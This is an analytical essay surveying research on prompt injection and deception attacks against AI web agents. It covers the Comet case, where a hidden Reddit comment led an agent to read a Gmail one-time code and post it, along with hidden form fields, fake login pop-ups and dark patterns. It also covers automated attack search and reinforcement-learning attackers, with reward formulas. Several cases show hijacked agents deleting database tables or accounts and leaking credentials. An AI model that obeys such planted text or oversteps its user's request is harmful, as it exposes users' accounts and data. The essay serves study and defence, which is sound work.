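In August 2025 Brave published *Agentic Browser Security*, which describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet, a browser that competes with Brave's. Brave's researchers had tested the attack on their own accounts. In the demonstration, the user only opens a Reddit discussion and asks Comet to summarise the page.

A Reddit comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it, so a person would have seen a blank bar. The Comet browser passed the page's content to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model began to follow the instructions in the comment.

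The agent went to the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It then started a login with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. The user was already logged in to Gmail in the same browser, so the agent opened the inbox and read the code. It then replied to the Reddit comment with the address and the code. Anyone who read the reply in time could have taken over the account.

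Each website in this chain worked roughly as designed. Reddit published a comment from one registered user and a reply from another. Perplexity showed account details to a browser with a valid login and emailed its code to the right address. Such a code is supposed to prove that the person logging in controls the inbox, and the agent did control it. Gmail displayed the message to a browser in which the inbox's owner had logged in. All three sites relied on the browser acting for its user, which it stopped doing when the model accepted a stranger's comment as part of its task.

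The failure was also easy to recognise from outside, because summarising a Reddit page doesn't require opening an inbox. Brave recommended that browsers check an agent's planned actions against the user's request, ask the user before doing anything sensitive, and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing.

Brave had reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and a later one appeared to work, but Brave added after publishing that further testing showed the problem still wasn't fully solved. Brave is a rival of Perplexity and has a commercial interest in its weaknesses. However, the attack needed only a Reddit account and ordinary browser features, which makes it a more realistic demonstration than most laboratory tests. Brave doesn't give a success rate.

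### Where the text can go

The form of a planted instruction affects which agents receive it and who else might notice:

- Hidden text is in the page's code, but the browser doesn't show it, or shows it too faintly for a person to notice. It reaches agents that read the DOM or the accessibility tree. An agent that works only from screenshots misses text that is completely invisible, but it may still read text that is merely faint.
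- Visible text, such as a comment or review, reaches nearly every kind of agent. People can see it too, but few users read every comment on a page they have asked an agent to summarise.
- Form fields are places where an agent expects to enter information, so an attacker can use a field's label to influence what goes into it.
- Images can contain written instructions, which reach agents that look at the page. Shapira and colleagues used an image to convince the agent OpenOperator that more content would load if it refreshed the page. It kept refreshing for several minutes and crashed.
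- Pop-ups cover part of the screen and invite a click. ISCLab's overview describes an attack by Zhang and colleagues in which agents clicked on planted pop-ups instead of continuing with the user's task. The attacker has to control the page or buy advertising space that allows a pop-up.

Appearance may matter less than this list suggests. According to the same overview, Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of planted text largely determined whether an attack worked, and that visual changes made very little difference.

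*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the Environmental Injection Attack, which is designed to steal personal information while an agent fills in a form. The attacker adds an invisible field to the page, often a copy of a real one, with a short label indicating that this is the right place for, say, the recipient's name. If the agent types the name there, the page sends it to the attacker and removes the extra field. The agent then carries on with the real form.

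The target was SeeAct, an agent that chooses each action in two steps. It first looks at a screenshot and describes what to do next, then reads the page's code to find the element that fits the description. An invisible field can't affect the first step, so SeeAct correctly decided to enter the recipient's name. The attack worked at the second step, where SeeAct picked the wrong field.

Liao and colleagues tested 177 such steps on saved copies of real websites. With GPT-4V as the model, the best version of the attack placed a copy of the real field just above the original and succeeded 70% of the time. The three versions they tried succeeded 38% to 45% of the time when averaged over different positions on the page. A copy at the bottom of the page worked only 4% of the time.

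They also tried to steal the user's entire request, which might reveal a whole travel plan. This failed every time with an invisible field, because SeeAct used the screenshot to decide what to type. When they made the text faintly visible, the success rate rose to 16%. An agent's design can matter a lot, since the same page was dangerous to only one half of SeeAct.

VirusTotal, a service that scans for malicious software, flagged none of the altered pages, because it looks for harmful code and the planted instructions were ordinary English. Warnings in the agent's general instructions made almost no difference. After a theft, the agent's next step was nearly always as good as it would have been without the attack, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

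One weakness of EIA as a model of real attacks is that the attacker must be able to change the website's code, either as a dishonest developer or by tampering with a software library the site uses. Someone with that access can already steal whatever visitors type into the form, whether or not the visitors use an agent. Liao and colleagues reply that users never type their full request to the agent into the page, so an ordinary attack can't steal it. That is fair, but it applies only to the version of EIA that targets the full request, which succeeded 16% of the time. The tests also covered only single steps on saved pages, and GPT-4V is long out of date.

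### Hijacking an agent that still finishes its job

If an agent doesn't write the out-of-office note a user asked for, the user will probably look into it. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has a reason to let the agent finish the user's task. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to do this. The agent starts the user's task, switches to the attacker's, and then returns to the user's.

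WebTrap plants up to three texts along a route through the site. The first looks like navigation help and contains nothing harmful, but is meant to get the agent used to following directions from the page. The second presents the attacker's task as a step the agent must complete before it can finish the user's task. The third, at the entrance to the restricted part of the site, contains instructions to go in, do the attacker's task and come back. An attacker model writes the texts to fit the pages around them. None of the texts requires the agent to give up the user's goal, so the agent has no obvious conflict to notice.

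Liu and colleagues tested WebTrap on extended versions of the WASP sites with the model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. On the longest GitLab tasks, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 66.7% of cases with one attempt each, compared with 58.3% for the strongest of WASP's own attacks. The gap was larger on shorter tasks, at 50% for WebTrap and 29.2% for the best alternative. Each setting appears to have had only 24 cases, so the gap on the longest tasks amounts to two cases.

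WebTrap did better at hiding the attack, at least on long tasks:

| Outcome of the run | Long web tasks | Medium web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals completed | 47.6% | 23.8% |
| Only the attacker's goal | 9.5% | 26.2% |
| Only the user's goal | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| Neither | 9.5% | 24.6% |

The best earlier attack completed both goals in 17.5% of long runs. On medium tasks, though, the user's task failed in slightly more than half of WebTrap's successful attacks, so WebTrap was less "stealthy" there.

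Liu and colleagues think long tasks make agents easier to steer, and tested this on an agent searching through folders. The deeper it had gone, the more likely it was to continue in the same direction, even after a wrong turn. It also became worse at confirming that a route was correct, but better at recognising a wrong one, because the file names became more informative near the end. Attacks succeeded more often at greater depth, but the reason isn't settled.

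They also argue that defences stop WebTrap only by making the agent much less useful, though their GitLab results show a smaller loss. A filter that checked each passage of a page and removed suspicious ones cut completed attacks from 66.7% to 4.2%. With the filter, the agent under attack finished the user's task in 58.3% of cases, compared with 75% without the filter and 95.8% with no attack. In the folder tests, however, the filter stopped every attack but also kept the agent from finishing any user task.

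The attacker in these experiments knew the layout of the ordinary part of the site and could place text at chosen points along the agent's path, but it didn't know exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers also made the attack easier by simplifying the harmful actions, so that an agent wouldn't look safe just because it was too clumsy to complete them.

### Who is harmed, and how close the attack is to the request

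StakeBench looks at online shopping, where an attack on one person's agent can harm somebody else. If a fake review leads an agent to buy a particular brand of headphones, the user may be happy with them, but the seller of a better pair loses a sale and the shop's reviews become less trustworthy.

The attacker in StakeBench controls only reviews, ratings and the information that sellers provide. Wang and colleagues wrote 264 cases and ran each three times on four combinations of agent and model, for 3,168 runs in total. In 1,296 of these runs the attacker had altered the user's own request, which requires much more access and served as a comparison. The other 1,872 used planted content. Attacks of that kind succeeded at these rates:

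| Agent | Model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% |
| Browser Use | GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Browser Use | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 45.3% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser but by less than one point on Browser Use, a difference that testing the models alone would not have shown.

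In StakeBench, attacks aimed at users, such as leaking their details or inducing a purchase, succeeded about half the time and disrupted the user's task in fewer than 19% of runs. Attacks aimed at sellers, such as distorting a rating or cancelling an order, succeeded 57% to 60% of the time and disrupted the task about twice as often. A shop that checks only whether its customers' agents finish their tasks would therefore miss many of the attacks on those customers. StakeBench also reports that almost every attack harms the platform, but this is less informative because its designers labelled every planted attack on a user or seller as harming the platform too.

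The most useful experiment varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's. The user always wanted to buy something. The planted text promoted another product of the same kind, promoted a product from a different category, or asked for something other than a purchase.

| Attacker's goal | Browser Use: attack succeeded | Browser Use: task disrupted | NanoBrowser: attack succeeded | NanoBrowser: task disrupted |
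|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of product | 70.8% | 12.5% | 79.2% | 8.3% |
| Different category | 30.6% | 9.7% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Not a purchase | 5.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 48.6% |

Attacks whose instructions were closest to the user's request succeeded most often and caused little disruption. Those with less related instructions mostly failed, but even a failed attack could stop the agent from completing the user's task.

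StakeBench's attack success rates may be so much higher than AgentDyn's because many of its attackers want a shopping agent to shop slightly differently, while AgentDyn's attackers want things that have little to do with the user's task. In AgentDyn, fixed attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against models of a similar generation. The benchmarks also use different agents and judge success differently. StakeBench uses GPT-5 as its judge, which agreed with people about 91% of the time on whether an attack had succeeded.

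Agents can sometimes notice when a review's text contradicts its star rating. Wang and colleagues paired a hostile review, meant to get an order cancelled, with either a bad or a good rating. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 55.6% of runs when the rating matched the review and in 19.4% when it didn't. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 86.1% of runs either way. Noticing a mismatch offers little protection because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating.

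### A page that asks for an email address

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets, and the ticket seller's page includes an instruction to confirm an email address before continuing. The agent should usually follow this instruction, even though a stranger wrote it and the user never mentioned it, because otherwise it can't buy the tickets.

Taken literally, the definition of indirect prompt injection covers this case, since the text is in content the agent reads and its author wants visitors to follow it. But an instruction is an attack only if it serves an adversary's goal at the user's expense. The agent has to guess whose goal the text serves, while a researcher who plants it already knows.

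An agent often can't tell from the wording that an instruction was planted. EIA's labels, for example, could have appeared on a legitimate form. Agents also need such labels to find their way around a page, as Liao and colleagues point out, so they can't ignore them all.

Knowing who wrote the text helps. A ticket seller, unlike someone commenting on the concert, is entitled to decide what its checkout requires. But the scaffold may lose this information when it turns the page into text, and the information doesn't help if the seller is dishonest or somebody has tampered with the site.

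Shapira and colleagues suggest giving a second model only the user's request and the agent's proposed action, without the web page, and asking whether the action follows from the request. Typing an email address into a ticket seller's form fits a request to buy tickets, but opening an inbox doesn't fit a request to summarise a Reddit page, so this check could have stopped the attack on Comet. It would be much less useful against a review that promotes a different brand of the product the user wanted, because buying that brand is consistent with the request.

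In some cases, the agent can't work out the right answer alone. If a page requires an email address before the user can read an article, some users would gladly give it and others would rather skip the article, so the agent should ask.

EIA's fake name field poses a different problem. The agent that fills it in is still trying to buy the user's gift card and hasn't taken on a new goal, but it mistakes the fake field for one of the shop's own.

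## Deceiving an agent without giving it instructions

Deception, as with EIA's fake form field, leaves the agent trying to do what its user asked but acting on false or slanted content.

Unlike injection, deception could work even on an agent that separates instructions from data perfectly. Such an agent would obey only its user and treat everything on a web page as information. Planted instructions would have no effect on it, but it would still need the information on the page to do its job.

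Suppose a user asks such an agent to buy the cheapest laptop with 32 GB of memory. A shop's search results show the price of each laptop with 8 GB, and the price of the extra memory appears only on the product page. The agent compares the prices in the search results and buys the laptop that looks cheapest, although another would have cost less with 32 GB. The site contains no instructions for the agent, and every price on it is correct.

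### Shops that favour some of their products

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, tested agents in shops like this one. They built nine simulated marketplaces and wrote 52 tasks, each with exactly one product that best met the user's request. The agents did each task in two versions of the marketplace, with the same products, prices and facts. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, "only a few left" notices and prices that leave out necessary extras until later. Everything the agent needed to know was true and available before it paid.

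Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% in the slanted one. If *R* is the rate of best purchases, E₀ the neutral marketplace and E the slanted one, the loss is

Δ = *R*(E₀) − *R*(E) = 78.6 − 17.3 = 61.3 percentage points

Like exploitability, Δ compares a result with a baseline, but it measures what the user loses and not what the shop gains.

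Where the shop placed products affected the agent's choices most. On the general shopping site, GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning bought the best product every time when the shop used no sales techniques. Sponsored placement alone reduced that rate to 63.3%, a slanted ranking to 75.0% and delayed prices to 83.3%. All eight techniques together reduced it to 51.7%.

In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

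Larger shops made the problem worse. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort found the best product in 90% of neutral runs. It found that product in none of 50 slanted runs, because it always stopped on the first page.

These figures don't show how often real shops mislead agents. CAVEAT uses all eight techniques at once and always to favour products other than the best one, whereas a real shop would sometimes promote the product the user should buy.

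### What a badge or a better position is worth

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how much individual features of a listing affect an agent's choice. Their mock shop showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had a task such as choosing a good stapler for a typical person. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges to isolate the effect of each. Each of three models made nearly 4,000 choices.

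They then fitted a standard model of consumer choice, in which every product has a score *U* and the agent picks product *j* with probability

P(*j*) = exp(*U*_j) / Σ_k exp(*U*_k)

Adding β to a product's score multiplies its odds by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to the score, multiplying the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises its chance to about 24%. The table gives the new chance for a product that started at 10%.

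| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

With the badge, a seller could raise its price by 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 or 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reducing its chance of a sale. A dishonest seller would therefore gain a lot from faking the badge.

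A product's position on the page also affected how often agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The models still favoured particular positions when they received a plain list of product data with no web page or pictures.

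Sellers can also use a language model to rewrite their listings. Allouah and colleagues gave a model the competitors' market shares and asked it to improve a single product's description without inventing features. On average, a single rewrite raised the product's share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model the buying agent used. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points.

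The experiment didn't alter the product photos, so it doesn't show how much altering them would change sales. WebInject's altered pages did steer agents, but the attack needed white-box access.

A shift in market share doesn't necessarily harm the user either, especially one who asked only for a good stapler. But the agents made some clear mistakes. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time.

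### False totals at the checkout

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) used false content. In one test, the checkout total was 20% too high. GPT-5.1 almost never clicked on a planted pop-up, but it accepted the inflated total every time it reached the checkout.

The researchers then added a rule to the agent's general instructions that required it to check that the total equalled the items plus shipping and taxes, less any discounts, and to stop if the amounts differed. GPT-5.1 still accepted the wrong total every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 90% of cases. GPT-5.1 detected the error more often when the total was one and a half times or twice the correct amount.

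A similar rule worked better against items that the shop had slipped into the cart. GPT-5.1 went ahead with the unwanted items in 11% of cases, down from 100%, but its task completion rate also fell from 53% to 9%. Shi and colleagues point out that these agents were still pursuing the user's goal but had failed to check the facts it depended on.

### Dark patterns, for agents and for people

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users against their interests, such as a box already ticked for premium delivery. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) assembled 700 tasks containing dark patterns, copying 100 from real websites and generating the other 600 on test sites. For instance, an agent might have to buy a bouquet for under $30 and untick the premium delivery. The agent could always complete the task without falling for the trick. The researchers also recruited 200 people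 and didn't tell them about the dark patterns.

| Who did the tasks | Fell for the trick, generated sites | Fell for the trick, copied real sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| o3 | 59.6% | 55.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% |

When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated sites, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks.

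The gap between agents and people depended on the trick. Claims about what other customers had bought or liked worked on people 17.7% of the time and on agents 60% to 94% of the time. The gap was much smaller when the site added costs or items without asking, which worked on people 54.5% of the time and on agents 50% to 86% of the time.

Other studies found agents less vulnerable. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. For *SusBench* (2025), Guo, Wolfe and colleagues inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and compared five agents with 29 people. Agents and people both avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time. Both avoided several more obvious tricks over 85% of the time, including fake social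 proof, which had fooled most of the agents in DECEPTICON. A trick's wording and design probably matter as much as its category, so none of these averages is a safe guide to how agents will behave on a new website.

### Larger models, longer reasoning and attempted defences

DECEPTICON found that larger models were deceived more often. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the share of runs in which the model was deceived rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer raised its share from 37.6% to 71.2%, but extra reasoning made no clear difference for o3.

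In one example, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. With little reasoning, Gemini closed the pop-up, dismissed it as marketing and chose another air fryer. With much more reasoning, it also closed the pop-up, but later took it as a hint that the product was good and bought it.

However, the weaker models may have avoided some tricks only because they got stuck before reaching them, for example on a page before the box they should have unticked. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of the tasks. In at least about half of its runs, it neither completed the task nor fell for the trick. This minimum assumes that it never did both in the same run. The equivalent minimum is 46% for Gemini with little reasoning and about 2% with the most reasoning.

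CAVEAT, which tested newer models, found the opposite trend. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase in the slanted shop 90.0% of the time, up from 51.7%. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% to about 50% and then levelled off. CAVEAT counts only the best purchase as a success, so an agent can't score well by getting stuck. Reasoning seems to help newer models in shops of ordinary size, but it didn't stop Sol from failing all 50 runs in the large shop.

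Cuvin and colleagues tried two defences. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agent's general instructions made the patterns 12% less effective on average. Using a second model to examine each page and point out suspicious elements made them 28.6% less effective. Both defences helped most against visible pressure, such as countdown timers, and less against misleading wording. Sometimes the agent recognised the trick and still chose the wrong option, for example because it had misread a double negative.

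In CAVEAT, Li and colleagues had more success by changing how the agent decides. Their agent writes down the user's requirements before browsing, and before buying it can call a tool that makes it justify its choice and look for missing facts. In the large shop, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 0% to 80%, while similar advice in a prompt reached only 13.3%. But the large-shop test had only five tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached just 4.2% on the ordinary tasks. The extra checking also made runs in the ordinary shop take 2.6 times as long.

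### A fake login page for any task

Phishing uses fake pages or messages to obtain login details and other private information. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to web agents. The attacker copies a real web page and adds a pop-up that presents logging in as a necessary step. The pop-up leads to a fake login page that asks for private information.

The attacker doesn't know what the user has asked for, so a language model writes the pop-up's text to suit the page. An online shop or a travel site often has a plausible reason to ask visitors to log in, whatever they came to do.

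The test used 80 copied pages and 1,175 ordinary tasks, and the agents had made-up personal details they could enter. With four language models running in Browser Use, the agents opened the fake login page in 93% of cases on average and entered private details in 86%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most consistent at filling in the form after opening the page. Guo and colleagues suggest that being better at finishing a task makes an agent easier to exploit with this attack. The attack also worked in 79% of cases on average across three agent programs running GPT-4o.

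LoginTrap works by giving the agent a false belief about what the user's task requires. It is presented as an indirect prompt injection, and its pop-up does direct the agent to log in. But an agent that ignored every instruction on the page might still see a login form in its way and conclude that it had to fill it in, as it would have to on many real sites. To avoid the trap, the agent would have to notice that the task didn't need a login or that the page was a copy.

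The tests started with the agent already on the fake page, but getting the victim there is the hardest part for a real phisher. The tests also gave the agent the private details directly. A design like Chrome's, which keeps stored passwords from the model, would leave the agent with less to give away. Guo and colleagues report that existing defences reduced the leaks but didn't stop them.

### A page presented as a game

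LayerX, which sells browser security, built a page that combines deception with planted instructions. The company calls the attack BioShocking, after a video game. Android Authority covered it in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (30 June 2026).

In LayerX's demonstration, the user asks an agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers to simple sums, so the agent learns that normal rules don't apply in the game. The last step sends it to the user's work GitHub account to copy login credentials, which it hands over to win. LayerX reports that all six products it tested did this: Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The credentials were in a harmless test file.

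The page contained instructions, and copying credentials went well beyond what the user had asked for, so this was hijacking. But the user had asked the agent to play, and playing a game requires following its directions. LayerX thinks the agents stopped applying their safety rules because they believed that nothing in the game had real consequences. That is possible, but LayerX doesn't describe testing the same request without the game, so it isn't clear how much the game contributed.

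No one appears to have independently replicated LayerX's attack. Harper's *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data* repeats LayerX's account without adding a test, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* cites LayerX for how the companies responded. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report, Anthropic's patch failed and the other three companies didn't reply. LayerX has a commercial interest in the result and doesn't say how many attempts it made, so its demonstration is evidence that the attack can work but not of how often it does.

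### Whether this is ordinary fraud

These deceptions can reasonably be treated like fraud against people. Fake shops, hidden fees and phishing pages existed before web agents, and people in DECEPTICON fell for about a third of the tricks. Some remedies don't depend on whether a person or an agent clicked the button. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission already has rules on hidden fees and misleading discounts, and a shop that has to refund misled customers has less reason to mislead their agents.

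An attacker can repeat one working trick on every copy of an agent. Suppose a scammer's tricks each fool 31% of people. Trying one on 1,000 people catches about 310, and the scammer can't easily tell in advance which ones. Now suppose that 1,000 users have identical agents that always react the same way, and that 31% of tricks work on them. A trick chosen at random catches either all 1,000 users or none, so it still catches 310 on average. But the scammer can test tricks on a private copy until one works, then use it to catch all 1,000.

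Real agents are less uniform than this. They can react differently to the same page from one run to the next, and different models have different weaknesses. Allouah and colleagues found that one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row of products to the top row, so a seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost the advantage. But LoginTrap worked on models from four companies, which suggests that some tricks work well across different models.

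Having many copies also helps the defender. Once a developer knows about a trick that works on its agent, it can update every copy, while people have to learn about a new scam one at a time. But the developer has to find out about the trick first, and a user whose agent paid slightly too much for a laptop may never report it.

Consumer law therefore seems better suited to established shops, which regulators can identify and fine, than to anonymous phishing pages. The usual advice to be suspicious protects less against these pages when the attacker can practice on the same agent that the victim uses.

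## Attackers that learn from a target's responses

An attacker with a private copy of an agent can use the agent's response to each attempt to plan the next. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by how they use this feedback. Static attacks, like most of those in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, are fixed templates that don't change with the target's responses. Search-based attacks revise a text for one case until it works or the attempts run out, then start again on the next case. The third kind trains an attacker model with reinforcement learning. The model's weights keep what it has learned, so it can write an attack for a new case straight away.

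A trained attacker may need tens of thousands of attempts before it works well, but after that each new attack takes very little work. A search needs no training, but it has to repeat its work for every case.

### Searching for a weak point in one task

Syros and colleagues built MUZZLE, a system that searches for attacks on browser agents. Its operator describes an ordinary user task and a goal for the attacker. Several language models then carry out the search in three phases, inside a sandbox of connected test websites that MUZZLE can reset after each run.

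In the first phase, reconnaissance, MUZZLE runs the agent on the user's task with no attack planted and records the traffic between the agent and its model. One language model condenses this record into a list of actions and page elements. Another ranks the elements where an outsider could write, based on how likely the agent is to see them, what permissions the attacker would need and how much text would fit. MUZZLE also gives the agent the attacker's goal as if it were an ordinary task, to learn which clicks the goal requires.

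In the synthesis phase, MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked element and reruns the user's task until the placeholder appears in the model's input. It saves that input so that it can replace the placeholder with each candidate text and ask the model only for its next action, which is much quicker than running the whole browser task each time. A candidate is promising if that action departs from the user's task.

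In the last phase, reflection, the agent does a full run with the chosen text in place. A judge model decides whether the agent ignored the text, started on the attacker's goal or completed it. If the agent's model received the text and ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the text. If the text never reached the model, or was cut off, MUZZLE tries the next element on its list.

Syros and colleagues report 44 attacks on four applications: a code-sharing site, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database tool. They count each successful run as an attack, so several of the 44 can have the same goal. They ran each of 20 combinations of goal, model and agent program five times, so 44 of the 100 runs succeeded. At least one run succeeded in 19 of the 20 combinations.

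Three of the 44 attacks crossed from one application to another. In two, text on the classified-ads site led the agent to log in to the database tool and delete a table of orders. In the third, text on the code-sharing site led it to delete the user's forum account. In all three, the agent had stored credentials for the second application, though the user's task didn't involve it.

The search also found details that a fixed template would miss. On the forum, replies to existing posts worked much better than new posts, which newer ones pushed down the busy feed before the agent arrived. GPT-4o often backed out of openly destructive steps such as deleting a repository, but in four of five runs it entered the user's name and password on a fake page disguised as a verification step.

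In a comparison on browser agents, MUZZLE's texts succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's fixed templates in 20%, but the test favoured MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals it had already achieved. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B without dedicated defences, so the results are weak evidence of how well the search would work against a well-defended browser with a current model. One typical run took about 15 minutes, and MUZZLE would have to start over for the next task.

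### Training an attacker on saved pages

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early attacker model that could apply what it had learned to new cases. It targeted SeeAct, the two-step browser agent that EIA also attacked, running on GPT-4V. The attack changes one detail of a single action. For example, when a user asks the agent to buy Microsoft shares, it buys Nvidia shares instead. The attacker hides the attack text in parts of the page's code that the browser doesn't display.

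To collect training data, the researchers had a general-purpose language model write many candidate texts, tried them on the agent, and sorted them into successes and failures. They then trained the attacker in two stages. The first made it more likely to write texts like the successful ones. The second, direct preference optimisation, used pairs of one success and one failure, and raised the probability of the success relative to the failure. The failures are useful because two texts that differ only slightly can have opposite results.

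The texts contain a blank that the attacker fills in. If a text worked with Nvidia, the attacker can replace Nvidia with Apple and reuse the text without querying the agent again.

AdvAgent succeeded on 97.5% of 440 tasks across four kinds of website, and on more than 88% when the agent had defences. Syros and colleagues point out that it was tested on static copies of pages. AdvAgent only had to make SeeAct take one wrong step on a page it was already viewing. The results don't show whether an agent on a live site would have reached that page, or whether an attack requiring several steps would have succeeded. As with EIA, the attacker also needs control over the page's code.

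### How a reward turns into training

AdvAgent's attacker learned from texts that another model had written in advance. In later methods, the attacker model writes its own texts during training, and the target's responses determine its reward. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, describe the writing as a sequence of decisions. Before the attacker chooses its *t*-th token (a word or piece of a word), the state is

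*s*_t = (*g*, *c*, *a*_1, …, *a*_(t−1))

where *g* is the attacker's goal, *c* is the user's task and its context, and each *a* is a token already written. Each choice adds one token to the end. When the text is complete, the target agent encounters it while working on the user's task. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 if it doesn't. No single token earns a reward of its own.

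Now write *z* for a case (a user task paired with an attacker's goal), *p* for a finished text, and π_φ for the attacker model with weights φ. Training looks for the weights that maximise

*J*(φ) = E[*r*(*z*, *p*)], where *p* comes from π_φ(*z*)

This is the average reward over the training cases and the texts the attacker writes for them. Since each reward is 0 or 1, the average equals the attack success rate with one attempt per case. Because the target's weights stay fixed, training the attacker amounts to searching for an approximate best response to the target.

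Most of these methods train on groups of attempts, using an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes *K* different texts for the same case, and each text's reward is compared with the group's average:

*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean) / standard deviation

The result, *A*_i, is called the advantage. Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely. If one text in a group of eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful text gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the other seven gets about −0.4.

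If all eight texts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. When all eight fail, it can't tell which came closest to succeeding.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. When each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of an informative group is

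1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

With *K* = 8 and *s* = 0.2, 83% of groups are informative. With *s* = 0.001, the attacker learns from only 0.8% of groups, or about one in 125. Very easy targets are also a problem, because only 34% of groups are informative at *s* = 0.95.

Researchers call the shortage of successful attacks reward sparsity. It gets worse as targets become more robust, which is when a tester most needs a strong attacker.

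### RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith

One solution is to add a target that the attacker can already beat. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains the attacker against a weak model and a strong one together, so that at least some of its texts succeed.

*Heads of Security* (2026), which tests a defence, gives an idea of how much practice this takes. It trained RL-Hammer attackers with 8 billion parameters on 310 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for tool-calling agents. Each attacker went through the cases 40 times and wrote eight texts per case each time, for a total of 99,200 texts.

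AutoInject, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes the reward instead. A second language model compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is better. The full reward is

*R* = α·*r*_attack + β·*r*_user + γ·*r*_better

where *r*_attack is the success of the attack, *r*_user is whether the agent also finished the user's task, and *r*_better is the estimate from the comparison. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. When two texts both fail, *r*_better can still favour one of them. The term *r*_user is optional, because an outside attacker often can't see whether the user's task was finished.

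In its main tests, AutoInject trains on one case at a time, with up to 260 attempts per case, so in practice it is close to a search. On AgentDojo, it succeeded in 58.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano. The best fixed templates succeeded in 23.6% and 1.6%, respectively, but AutoInject had many more attempts.

It is fairer to compare AutoInject with another search method. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, AutoInject reached 36.6%, and an evolutionary search with the same number of attempts reached 13.9%. On two small open models, the two methods did about equally well. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of the evolutionary search from *The Attacker Moves Second* because the original code wasn't public.

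On the same banking tasks, training the attacker helped more against the more robust model, GPT-5-nano. Against GPT-4.1-nano, keeping the best text from an untrained attacker succeeded in 90.5% of cases, compared with 97.7% for the full method. Against GPT-5-nano, the untrained attacker succeeded in 17.4% of cases, training without the comparison reward in 25.0%, and the full method in 36.6%.

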